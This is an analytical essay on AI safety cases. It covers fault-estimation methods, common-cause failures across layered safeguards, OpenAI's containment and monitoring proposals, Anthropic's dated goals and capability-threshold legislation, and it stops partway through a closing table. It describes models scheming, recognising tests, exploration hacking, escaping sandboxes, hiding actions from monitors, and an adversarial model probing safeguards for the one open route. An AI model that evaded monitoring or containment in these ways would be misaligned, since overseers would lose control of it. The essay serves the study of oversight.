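Detecting one fault doesn't show how many others the tests would miss, so passing them doesn't show that a model is aligned. Exceeding its authority is also among the easier faults to detect in a model, because it shows in what the model does. A model that waited for a better opportunity would have passed. The problem may also be smaller than the failure suggests, since OpenAI's own researchers had found that agents did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use.

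OpenAI could learn more by having two teams test the model separately and comparing their lists of faults. If one team finds 10 faults, the other finds 8, and 4 appear on both lists, the second team has found 40% of the first team's faults. If its 8 faults are also 40% of the total, there are about 20. The teams have found 14 between them, so about 6 remain undiscovered. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The method assumes that the teams search independently and that all faults are about equally easy to find. It would therefore underestimate the number of well-hidden faults, but a reviewer could treat the result as a minimum.

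If OpenAI retrains the model until it passes, a reviewer should ask which tests the company didn't use in the retraining, and how the model did on those.

### Objections from safety engineering

Some of the engineers whose methods AI developers have borrowed are unhappy with the result. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that most safety cases for frontier AI start too late. A developer finishes a model, tests it, and argues that it is safe to release because nobody could find a serious problem. No one certifies an aircraft engine on that basis. Engineers do test engines by firing birds into them, but they consider an engine safe mainly because of design decisions they made and recorded over years to reduce known hazards.

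In established practice, engineers start a safety case before development and continue it until the system goes out of use. They list the hazards, try to eliminate each one, reduce those they can't, and record who accepted the remaining risk and why. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers can't cite the success of safety cases in nuclear power and aviation if they leave out the practices behind it. They sketch an alternative for two hazards, deceptive alignment and help with weapons of mass destruction. For each, the developer would have to present evidence from development, release and the period after release.

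Feakins and colleagues also find errors of technique. One published template uses evidence to directly support the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, omitting the argument that should connect the two. AISI's researchers had implied elsewhere that arguments about a company's organisation and culture matter only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues suspect the reverse, because the less anyone understands a system, the more its safety depends on the people who run it.

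The debate sketch avoids much of this criticism. Its main evidence is the design of the training process, and it covers the whole period of use. But it includes little about how a company would have decided to build such a model, or who would accept the remaining risk.

However, established methods don't supply the missing evidence about a model's aims. Feakins and colleagues give an example of risk reduction in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, cut the rate of scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent, and suggest that a developer might accept the remaining risk. But unlike a valve whose failure rate an engineer measures, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better. The real rate of scheming could therefore be far from 1 per cent, in which case a hazard log would record the wrong number. Feakins and colleagues accept that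 many quantitative methods from their field may not work well for frontier AI.

British safety regulation also requires companies to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". A company may stop when further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. On its own, this principle sets no upper limit on risk. If nobody knows a practicable way to make a model safer, its developer could meet the standard while the risk was still far above 0.1 per cent.

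#### Whether writing a safety case biases the writer

According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt says that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" on the people who write them, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A team that has to argue for safety has a reason to look for supporting facts and to stop looking once the argument seems complete. The danger is greater when the team's employer is waiting to release the product.

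Feakins and colleagues reply that engineers already know this problem as "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision somebody has already made. They propose gathering evidence about risks throughout development, so that the safety case records that work instead of replacing it. This would help, but the people gathering the evidence would still work for the developer.

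Another possible reply is to write risk reports, which don't commit the writer to a conclusion in advance, though in practice they are less neutral than the name suggests. Anthropic's 2025 report opens by saying that it will argue that the company's models "do not pose a significant risk", and the one on Opus 4.6 states the same aim in nearly the same words. The outside reviews are better evidence that the bias is manageable, because METR found weaknesses that the writers had missed and Anthropic corrected some of them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also objects to the use of a survey of Anthropic's own staff, because METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

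Greenblatt's worry is therefore a good reason not to leave the final judgment to the developer, but a weaker reason to give up written arguments. METR could identify the faulty steps in Anthropic's reasoning only because Anthropic had written them down.

### The research still to do

Some of the work needed for the debate-based case is ordinary research. Experimenters can run deeper debates, include questions where the debaters have more skill than the judge but no more information, and measure which mistakes human judges make most often. They can also train models to practise exploration hacking and test whether the proposed checks detect it. AISI's researchers want to combine prover-estimator debate with cross-examination, which would make it harder to change the meaning of a word partway through an argument.

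Developers could improve their risk reports sooner. METR recommended that Anthropic test its monitors on models with known faults, keep fuller records of incidents, and find ways to put an upper bound on what models can do in tasks lasting tens or hundreds of hours. A developer could also state a numerical limit on risk before it assesses a model, even if its estimate is rough. Reviewers would then know what they were being asked to confirm.

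The D.C. Circuit wanted plausible reasons to expect each remaining step by the deadline. For a guarantee against exploration hacking, however, the researchers who knew the step best had several ideas in 2025 but no working method, and they expected to need new tools for reading a model's internals. Even if they succeed, the safety case would cover honest answers in a setting where no single mistake is disastrous. They had only early ideas for extending it to a model whose first serious mistake could be catastrophic.

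## Whether several partial arguments add up to strong assurance

None of the four routes can yet assure the safety of a frontier model in general use, but a developer might not need a single route that can. A misaligned model causes serious harm only if the safeguards around it also fail, so evidence of alignment and evidence of control together can support a stronger safety claim than either could alone.

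Combining claims can also weaken a case, because each premise added to a single argument, like the four in the control argument, is one more thing that could be false. A second argument for the same conclusion helps, because the case then fails only if both arguments are wrong. It helps less if both could be wrong for the same reason.

### The independence calculation

Suppose three safeguards each miss 10 per cent of the harmful actions that a model attempts. If they are independent, a miss by one doesn't change the chance that the others will miss too, so the chance that all three miss the same action is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent.

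Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's misses come from one cause that disables all three. That cause lets through 1 per cent of all harmful actions. Each safeguard misses another 9 per cent for reasons of its own, so the chance that all three miss is about

0.01 + 0.09³ = 0.0107

or 1.1 per cent, roughly ten times the figure for independent safeguards. Almost all of it comes from the shared cause, so adding more safeguards of the same kind hardly helps.

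| Safeguards | All miss, if independent | All miss, if a tenth of each one's misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.007% |

Testing each safeguard by itself would not reveal the difference, because each would still miss 10 per cent. To see it, a developer would have to test the second safeguard on actions that got past the first, where it misses 18 per cent, and the third on actions that got past both, where it misses 59 per cent. To keep the share of actions that all three miss within twice what it would be if their misses were independent, the developer would have to show that no more than about 1 per cent of each safeguard's misses have a shared cause.

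### How nuclear engineers estimate shared failures

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several safeguards fail together for the same reason, such as the flood that could disable both backup generators in the hypothetical nuclear plant. If a tenth of each generator's failures had a shared cause, the cooling pumps would lose power about once in 9,250 years instead of once in 100,000.

The calculation for the three safeguards uses the beta-factor model. *Beta Factor Model*, a help page from the software company PTC, describes it as the most basic model of common-cause failures. Beta is the share of a component's failures that come from the common cause, and the model assumes that this cause disables every component in the group. More detailed models allow for a cause that disables only some components, such as two pumps out of four.

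Engineers get these numbers from failure records. For the American nuclear regulator, the NRC, staff at Idaho National Laboratory search the failure reports that plants file and enter the failures that contributed to common-cause events in a database. If the records showed 200 generator failures, 10 of them part of joint failures, a simple estimate of beta would be 5 per cent. Analysts also have to decide which components could fail together, and they usually group those that share a mission, manufacturer, maintenance routine or environment. According to a 2025 NRC report, uncertainty in this work can lead analysts to overestimate the danger, so assuming the worst about every similar pair is not always right.

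Engineers can also lower beta through design. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) quotes an NRC definition of defence in depth (using several layers of protection) that includes "redundant and diverse" safety functions. Two identical diesel generators provide redundancy. Replacing one with a bank of batteries adds diversity, so fewer things can disable both power sources. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that predict the consequences of their actions, similarly recommends giving AI safeguards partly independent observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted sensor or learned component could not defeat them all.

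### What could defeat several AI safeguards at once

Developers test a model to estimate how well aligned it is, what it can do, and how reliably monitors catch it misbehaving. A model that recognises tests could distort all three estimates. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that such models have become more common.

Even if safeguards fail independently, the developer can be wrong about all of them at once. Suppose three independent safeguards each miss 10 per cent of the time in tests. There is a 95 per cent chance that these results are accurate, and a 5 per cent chance that the model behaved differently under test and each safeguard really misses half the time. The overall chance that all three miss is then about 0.7 per cent, seven times the 0.1 per cent calculated from the test results alone. Most of that 0.7 per cent comes from the possibility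 that the tests were wrong, and improving the safeguards' test scores would not make that less likely.

Safeguards built from similar models could share blind spots. Two copies of a model, for example, may overlook the same trick because they learned from the same data. Developers already use models to grade answers in training, judge audits, watch agents and attack sandboxes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. A nuclear analyst would consider grouping components that come from one manufacturer and do related jobs, because they could fail together. A person reading transcripts and a probe reading activations are less likely to overlook the same trick, though both could still miss an action that looks entirely ordinary.

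Some safeguards that look like separate layers also work as one. In the monitoring that Help Net Security describes, classifiers scan a model's internal activity and pass possible concerns to automated investigators. If the investigators receive only what the classifiers flag, they can't catch anything the classifiers missed. If each stage missed 10 per cent of the harmful actions it received, the two together would miss 19 per cent. The second stage can still be worthwhile because it removes false alarms, but a safety case shouldn't multiply the two miss rates.

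A mistaken assumption about capability could do even more damage. A developer who underestimates a model may build too weak a sandbox, trust written reasoning that the model can disguise, and take the absence of suspicious behaviour as a sign of good aims. Anthropic's 2025 case for Opus 4 depended on judgements of capability, since two of its three main claims were about what the model could not do. Growing capability can also weaken several safeguards at once. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. A sandbox also becomes easier to escape.

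#### An opponent that looks for gaps

The previous edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compared layered defence to combining vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together greatly reduce infection although none is fully effective. It called for independent, overlapping layers, but considered such methods unlikely to be sufficient on their own. Unlike a virus, a capable misaligned model might examine the safeguards before choosing where to attack.

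Suppose there are 1,000 ways to cause some harm and each of three independent safeguards blocks 900 of them. On average, one way gets past all three. A model that chooses at random succeeds 0.1 per cent of the time, but a model that can work out which way is open succeeds on its first attempt. The 0.1 per cent figure therefore applies only to a model that can't choose well, even if the safeguards are independent.

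The risk also depends on what the developer does after catching an attempt. With a combined miss rate of 1.1 per cent, a misaligned model would succeed about 1 per cent of the time if the developer shut it down after the first caught attempt. If the developer only blocked each caught attempt and let the model continue, 100 independent attempts would give it about a 66 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's rule is that staff should pause activity that has likely violated a critical security boundary unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. A pause would protect as well as a shutdown only if the developer didn't restart the same model with the same aims.

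### OpenAI's proposals

OpenAI has gone further than most developers in describing how its safeguards are supposed to work together. It made these statements after its agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledged that such cases would be difficult to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each level of AI capability brings new complexity. The Indian Express describes three pillars of the proposal, which are alignment training, containment and monitoring. The implied argument is that training should make harmful actions rare, containment should limit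 the effects of those that remain, and monitoring should reveal them in time for someone to intervene. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer who followed them would still need another case for letting anyone use the finished model.

The November statement also covers that later use. OpenAI has four layers of protection: alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. During research, when alignment is least certain, it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring. When its employees start using a model for practical work, the model may get access to the wider internet, Slack, company code and internal infrastructure, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from IT之家. OpenAI then relies more on alignment, system-level protection and live monitoring.

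So sandboxing provides less protection just as the model becomes able to do more harm. If the sandbox had caught 90 per cent of harmful actions independently of the other safeguards, removing it would raise the combined miss rate tenfold. OpenAI can't yet fully rely on alignment during research, so wider access is justified only if the evidence of alignment improves considerably before that access begins. Much of that evidence comes from testing the model, so the problem of test awareness applies here too.

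#### Whether OpenAI estimates dependence

OpenAI says that if one layer of protection fails, others help prevent harm, limit the consequences or alert staff, and that it evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient. It doesn't give a figure there for how often one cause would defeat several layers, so a reader can't tell whether the combined failure rate is closer to the 0.1 per cent or the 1.1 per cent in the example.

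Several of the proposals address shared causes of failure. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI recommends that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. If graders rewarded innocent-looking reasoning, alignment training could teach the model to evade monitoring, so one safeguard would weaken another. OpenAI also wants developers to track whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that block further progress, and to store transcripts where nobody can alter them. IT之家 reports that OpenAI's "Control Room" can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI built it into the systems that run the models, so it doesn't depend on each project having its own working shutdown.

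A failure in September illustrates why containment needs testing against models that search for gaps. A model in training used a flaw in the network configuration to get limited internet access, so the model misbehaved and the isolation failed on the same occasion. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. One incident can't establish a rate, but a sandbox's record with well-behaved models is little evidence that it will hold when a model tries to get out.

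thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought that full implementation of the September guidelines would put developers far ahead of where they were. He did not think it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, and he worried about relying on a list of risks. That worry applies especially to shared causes, because a cause missing from the list is also missing from the plans for every layer. The guidelines include pre-mortems, in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain why. These could turn up some of the missing causes, though they wouldn't measure how often the causes occur.

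Bengio and colleagues treat layered defence as a core principle of managing AI risk, while reporting that attackers still often get past current safeguards. That supports using several layers, but also suggests that each layer's miss rate may be well above zero against determined attackers. A developer who wants to claim a very low combined miss rate needs to measure it with the layers working together.

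### Measuring dependence

The most direct method is to have a model attempt many harmful actions in a protected setting with every safeguard running, and record which safeguards miss each action. By the 3/n rule, showing that one safeguard misses fewer than 10 per cent takes about 30 representative attempts without a miss. Showing that three together miss fewer than 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 attempts without one that gets past all of them. Assuming that the safeguards fail independently would let the developer skip almost all of these attempts, so a reviewer should ask what supports that assumption. Some attempts would also have to come from models trained to look for gaps. Like other model organisms, these may differ from models that acquired the behaviour on their own.

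Real incidents could provide more evidence. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, including attempts to escape sandboxes and evade monitoring. For each one, a developer could record which safeguards the model encountered, which failed, and why. thezvi wants an attempt to count as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up for strategic reasons. That would help because a blocked attempt shows how the remaining safeguards performed after alignment failed.

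But incident records leave out the most important cases. A monthly test will find a generator that won't start, but a harmful action that gets past every safeguard may leave no sign. The records would make joint failures look rarer than they are. Estimating the hidden cases by comparing what two safeguards caught, as with the two teams of testers earlier, would not solve the problem. If both safeguards tend to catch the same easy cases, their lists overlap heavily and the estimate comes out too low.

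Outside evaluators may soon provide part of this evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research will examine whether selected OpenAI models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and, if so, whether existing safeguards would detect it. This would test how one layer performs when another has failed. METR will assess alignment and monitoring separately, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. If METR also reported how well monitoring detected the behaviour that alignment training had failed to remove, outsiders could begin to judge how much the two layers' failures overlap.

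### The record behind other industries' confidence

Defenders of layered arguments can point out that no safety-critical industry relies on a single kind of evidence. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* finds versions of layered defence in nuclear power, aviation, chemical plants, biosecurity and the design of nuclear weapons. These fields resemble frontier AI in their damaging failures, complex systems and uncertain threats. Their engineers combine tests of parts, analysis of designs, inspections and records of use, none of which would be enough alone. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches at OpenAI, resigned in October 2026 and called on AI companies to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports. According to Asianet Newsable, he wanted enough redundancy that one person's error couldn't cause a catastrophe, but he also thought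 developers needed new science to make models behave safely when nobody is watching.

The comparison supports using diverse safeguards, but it is weaker support for a particular estimate of how likely they are to fail. Nuclear engineers estimate common-cause failures from past failures in operating plants, and those records remain relevant because pumps and generators change little from year to year. By contrast, OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra, and each new model could change both how often the safeguards fail and how often they fail together. Even for aircraft software, where engineers had long experience, Littlewood and Strigini found that combining different kinds of evidence was not enough to demonstrate the required reliability.

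Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, gives another reason to doubt that the methods transfer easily. Safety engineers begin by deciding what belongs to the system and under what conditions it will operate, and they usually focus on harm from intended use rather than adversarial use. Long argues that trying to do this for a highly capable AI immediately raises unsolved scientific problems. An engineer can treat a pump as a part with a failure rate, but a misaligned model would be both a part of the system and an adversary of its other parts.

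How serious these objections are depends on the safety standard. If three safeguards together miss 1.1 per cent of harmful attempts, and the developer permanently withdraws a model after the first attempt anyone catches, the chance of catastrophe stays below 0.1 per cent as long as the chance that the model is dangerously misaligned is under about 9 per cent. Developers could plausibly gather evidence for figures like these in a restricted setting, provided the model could not reliably identify which attempts the safeguards would miss. The stricter threshold of one in ten million is much harder to meet. Even if each safeguard misses only 1 per cent of attempts, only a hundredth of those misses have a cause common to all three, and the chance of misalignment is 1 per cent, the chance of catastrophe is about one in a million, which is still ten times too high. Nobody has shown how to establish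 any of those three figures for a frontier model.

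## Whether a deadline could bring any route into practice

A legislature might hope that developers would learn to establish such figures if the law set a date for doing so. American carmakers had known about the catalytic converter since the 1950s, but they fitted it to most new cars only when emission limits for 1975 took effect. A deadline could do the same for AI assurance if four things are true:

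1. People can name the steps that remain.
2. Developers could put more effort into those steps but are holding it back.
3. Somebody could tell whether a developer had succeeded.
4. The steps fit within the lead time.

The D.C. Circuit's test for a credible path covers whether the steps are named and whether there is enough lead time. A deadline works by penalising delay, so it also matters whether developers are holding back effort. If they are already doing all they can, a deadline changes little. And if nobody can recognise success, a developer can meet the deadline with a document that only looks like assurance.

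Extra effort also speeds up only the work that people can divide among themselves. Suppose a method needs 120 person-years of engineering, plus four six-month experiments, each designed using the results of the one before. A team of 20 would need six years, and a team of 60 two years. With 200 people, the engineering would take about seven months, but the experiments would still take two years.

For a deadline to work, developers must also expect the government to enforce it. Suppose staying off the market would cost a company $1 billion a month, but the company sees a 90 per cent chance of an extension. Avoiding a month of delay is then worth only about $100 million to the company. Carmakers got looser limits for 1975, so an AI developer would have some reason to expect an extension.

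### Anthropic's dated goals

Anthropic's roadmap (2026) gives some evidence of the effect deadlines can have. It sets public safety goals with target dates, which the company hopes will act as a "forcing function" on its own departments. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of goals the company has met, changed or dropped, preserves their original wording and often a statement of confidence.

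| Goal | Original target | Stated confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | High | Finished 29 March |
| Choose and start ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | High | Done by 2 April |
| List what extreme security would require | 15 May 2026 | None given | Moved to 30 September, then broadly met |
| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | None given | Counted as met on 8 July |
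| Prototype that ties outputs to a model's weights | 30 September 2026 | None given | Met |
| Alignment assessments, including interpretability | 1 October 2026 | High, but moderate for interpretability | Partly met; retired 19 October |
| Automated search for jailbreaks that equals human hunters | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Met 6 October 2026 |

Anthropic's alignment goal, set in February 2026, came closest to what a safety law would need. Anthropic undertook to assess any significantly more capable model before releasing it and to assess, within a reasonable time of first use, new internal models that might pose notable risks. It aimed to use interpretability to add to what behavioural tests showed. It also promised to "thoroughly red-team" its arguments that its models are aligned, probably by running its assessments on models built to be misaligned and hard to catch. It was only moderately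 confident about interpretability because studying a new model's internals might take longer than preparing the model for release.

When Anthropic graded the goal on 19 October, it reported that all its recent system cards included evidence from interpretability, but that it had tested its arguments on model organisms "not as extensively as we had intended when drafting this goal". It then retired the goal while it reflected on which goals are most effective for alignment. It promised to publish more of its thinking and to keep updating Claude's constitution, the public document that describes how the model should behave, but it set no new dated goal for alignment assessments.

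The missing red-teaming would have helped show how often the assessments overlook a misaligned model, and so how far a clean result can be trusted. The shortfall was hard to judge because "thoroughly" in the goal could mean five test models or 500. If the goal had been to find the flaw in at least 90 of 100 models built by a separate team, anyone could have checked whether it was met.

Under the same goal, Anthropic had also promised to check a representative sample of its training data and rewards against the constitution. It did, found nothing its existing reviews weren't already catching, and stopped running the check routinely. A later run also flagged nothing. The data may have been clean, or the check may have been poor at finding problems. Planting bad examples in the data would help show which.

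By contrast, the jailbreak goal had a clear criterion for success. A jailbreak is a way of getting past a model's safeguards against misuse, and Anthropic pays outsiders who find one. Its automated system attacked three generations of the classifiers that block help with biological weapons, using the same eight questions the outsiders had been given. Across the 24 combinations of question and classifier, the system beat the best human attempt in 23 and equalled it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human contests had taken weeks or months. Anthropic had said that progress on this research problem might be hard to predict, but it met the goal almost three months early.

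So a deadline can work for research as well as for routine engineering, if people can tell when the research has succeeded. Seven goals are too few to establish much more than that, and Anthropic chose, graded and revised all of them itself. A legal deadline would add a penalty and, ideally, an outside judge. These would probably have led to more red-teaming of the alignment arguments, because building more test models and running the assessments on them takes labour but no new discovery. That work would still have measured how often the assessments miss planted flaws, and it is doubtful whether that rate applies to natural ones.

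Anthropic's decision to postpone one of its goals is a reason for caution about fixed dates. The company delayed its list of extreme security measures so that the people involved could work on more ordinary security improvements, which it thought would do more for safety. A law that fixed the date of the list might have made the company less secure. A law could reduce this risk by setting a date for a result and leaving the method open, but regulators would then need to know how to measure the result.

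The same project shows that forecasts of difficulty can be too pessimistic. In May, after early discussions, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments and tested how much they slowed people down, and it was planning to run some of its models in isolated environments soon. The project was incomplete, because Anthropic had put little work into the matching physical security, but five months of work had evidently changed its view of what was practical.

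### What the incidents of 2026 produced

OpenAI had no legal deadline in September 2026, but it had a strong reason to hurry. It had stopped training its most capable models after one reached the internet through a configuration error, and it was losing ground to its rivals every day of the pause. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had configured its own services. These weaknesses let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training 11 days after the pause began.

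Containment suits this kind of pressure because an escape is easy to recognise and engineers know how to repair most of the flaws that allow one. OpenAI evidently could do in days what it had not done in the previous months. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February, but nobody had known then that the bug was a security problem, and no new version had come out.

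Outside confirmation took longer than the repairs. On 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, described several new weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. If a legal deadline required assurance to be independently checked, developers would have to finish their own work well before the date.

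Anthropic's recent changes suggest that developers could put more effort into safety. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that over several months the company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams responsible for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running its models, and was moving more than 100 others. It also postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and said it would wait longer if progress by then was insufficient. Diario TI adds that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. The number of people moved implies that Anthropic could have been doing considerably more of this work before.

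Most of the results either company can show from this effort concern security and monitoring. An incident also helps engineers by revealing which part of a system failed. After an escape, OpenAI knew it should examine its network configuration. A deadline for proving that a model has no hidden aims would not help researchers work out where to look.

### Whether AI systems could do the research in time

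If AI systems could do much of the remaining research, work that now looks likely to take a decade might take a few years. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in August 2026 that automated alignment research had mitigated ten target failures. This is encouraging for failures that someone has already identified, because researchers can measure them before and after a proposed fix. It is much weaker evidence about failures that nobody has chosen as targets. Even if the ten had been a random sample of all failures, and the method had worked on every one it tried, it could still not work on about a quarter of the rest (a method that works 74 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of working ten times in a row).

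The harder problem is checking results when there is no simple measure of success. Suppose AI systems propose 1,000 safety improvements a week, of which 50 work. If human reviewers accepted 90 per cent of the good proposals and 10 per cent of the bad ones, they would approve 45 good proposals and 95 bad ones, so only about a third of the approved work would be sound. Doubling the number of proposals would also double the number of bad ones approved. If the AI systems had learned to write proposals that reviewers like, or were trying to mislead the reviewers, a larger share of the bad proposals would be accepted.

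AI labour therefore helps some routes much more than others. A proof assistant can check an AI-written proof mechanically, and a successful escape from a sandbox shows that the sandbox is insecure. Auditors can score an AI-designed auditing tool on models whose flaws they planted. But if an AI system proposes a training method to prevent exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them, a reviewer checking whether the method worked faces the same problem the method was supposed to solve.

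The same systems also speed up the development of more capable models. According to Diario TI, which cites TechCrunch, METR found that Anthropic's rate of progress on capabilities had almost doubled in a year, mainly because the company used its own AI, although Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons. Suppose that at the old speeds a safety method would take 36 months, and the models that need it would arrive in 18. If AI doubles the speed of both, the method takes 18 months and the models arrive in nine. In general, if the safety work would take S months, the models would arrive in C months, and AI speeds up the safety work a times and the capability work b times, the method is ready first only if

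a / b > S / C

In this example, AI would have to speed up safety research more than twice as much as it speeds up capabilities.

Some policies could raise that ratio. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using the model for research on making successors more capable. During the wait, staff can use the model for safety and security research once Anthropic has confirmed that it is safe to use internally. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for models much more capable than their predecessors. If a company would otherwise produce a new generation every four months, this could stretch the interval to six or seven months. The effect might be smaller, because the company could keep using its older models in the meantime. The benefit also depends on whether the new model does honest safety research, which people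 may not yet know when the wait begins.

There may be little time to arrange any of this. Anthropic thinks it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams, including those in AI, as soon as early 2027. It expects to have accomplished most of the goals in its roadmap by then, and the roadmap still lists consistent, systematic alignment audits as a goal.

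### The proposals of 30 November

Leaders of AI companies published two proposals on 30 November 2026 that would tie safety requirements to what a model can do rather than to a fixed date.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier. As Mynavi News and Diario TI summarise them, developers would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and before they release it. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and independent evaluators would have access similar to an employee's. Authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency would choose the thresholds, and Amodei proposes no values.

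A requirement triggered by a capability threshold has a clear advantage over a fixed date, because it takes effect whenever the capability arrives. A dangerous model might arrive a year before a fixed date, and the law would then come too late. A threshold also gives a developer that is close to it a reason to slow down until its safety work catches up. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), argued for slowing the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention "has time to keep up".

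Without numbers, though, nobody can tell whether such a requirement is easy, demanding or impossible to meet. A complete rule would need both a capability threshold and a limit on how often safeguards fail. For example, it might bar companies from deploying any model that scores above a certain level on a test of cyberattack skills unless outsiders have shown that its safeguards miss fewer than one harmful attempt in 100. If the limit were one in ten million, the rule would currently amount to a ban.

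Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours after Amodei's. They argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that their essay doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei wants the law to decide these questions, whereas Altman and Brockman rely on standards agreed between companies.

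OpenAI does suggest a measure of capability, perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to each word that actually came next. If the model gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. Lower values mean better prediction. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that the measure is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI's figures also come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

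Perplexity measures only the capability half of the rule. For the safety half, NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability. This is a sensible starting point because researchers can already measure monitorability to some extent, control arguments depend on it, and a requirement to maintain it would push against a currently unfavourable trend. But OpenAI has not proposed a minimum level, so a company could not yet fail the test.

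Altman and Brockman also doubt that alignment would be enough for the most capable systems. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* quotes their warning that even with perfectly aligned AI, something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". On that view, a developer with a flawless safety case for alignment might still have to stop at a limit, so developers would have to meet a stricter standard than any of the four routes now aims at.

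#### Whether developers would satisfy the rules in name only

Rules like these could easily produce paperwork. thezvi supports mandatory risk assessments but doubts that anyone could specify a report that an unwilling company couldn't easily game. He says Anthropic has already written a safety framework to satisfy SB 53, a California law, that is separate from the policy it actually follows. He also thinks the companies have not fully given evaluators the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

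This objection is strongest where success is hard to recognise. A company can write a persuasive report about its model's aims whether or not those aims are good. It would be harder to fake a good score in a blind audit where outsiders have planted flaws in the models. A regulator could require such tests now, but it would need enough access to be sure the company was using the same methods on its real models.

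The Business Times reports that sweeping Democratic victories in the midterm elections and growing public concern have made safety legislation more likely. But Diario TI reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, thinks Anthropic's lobbying aims at minimal oversight, regardless of what its chief executive's essays recommend. If companies expect to weaken a requirement before it takes effect, they have less reason to prepare for it.

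### What each route could support, and when

The ratings below are rough judgments about a requirement set at the end of 2026. "Likely" means a better than even chance, "possible" means a real chance that a legislature should not count on, and "unlikely" means that no one has given a plausible reason to expect it. The ratings assume that AI systems do a growing share of the research and that people still have to check it.

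| Route | Claim supported now | Steps left | Obstacle of principle | One year | Three years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
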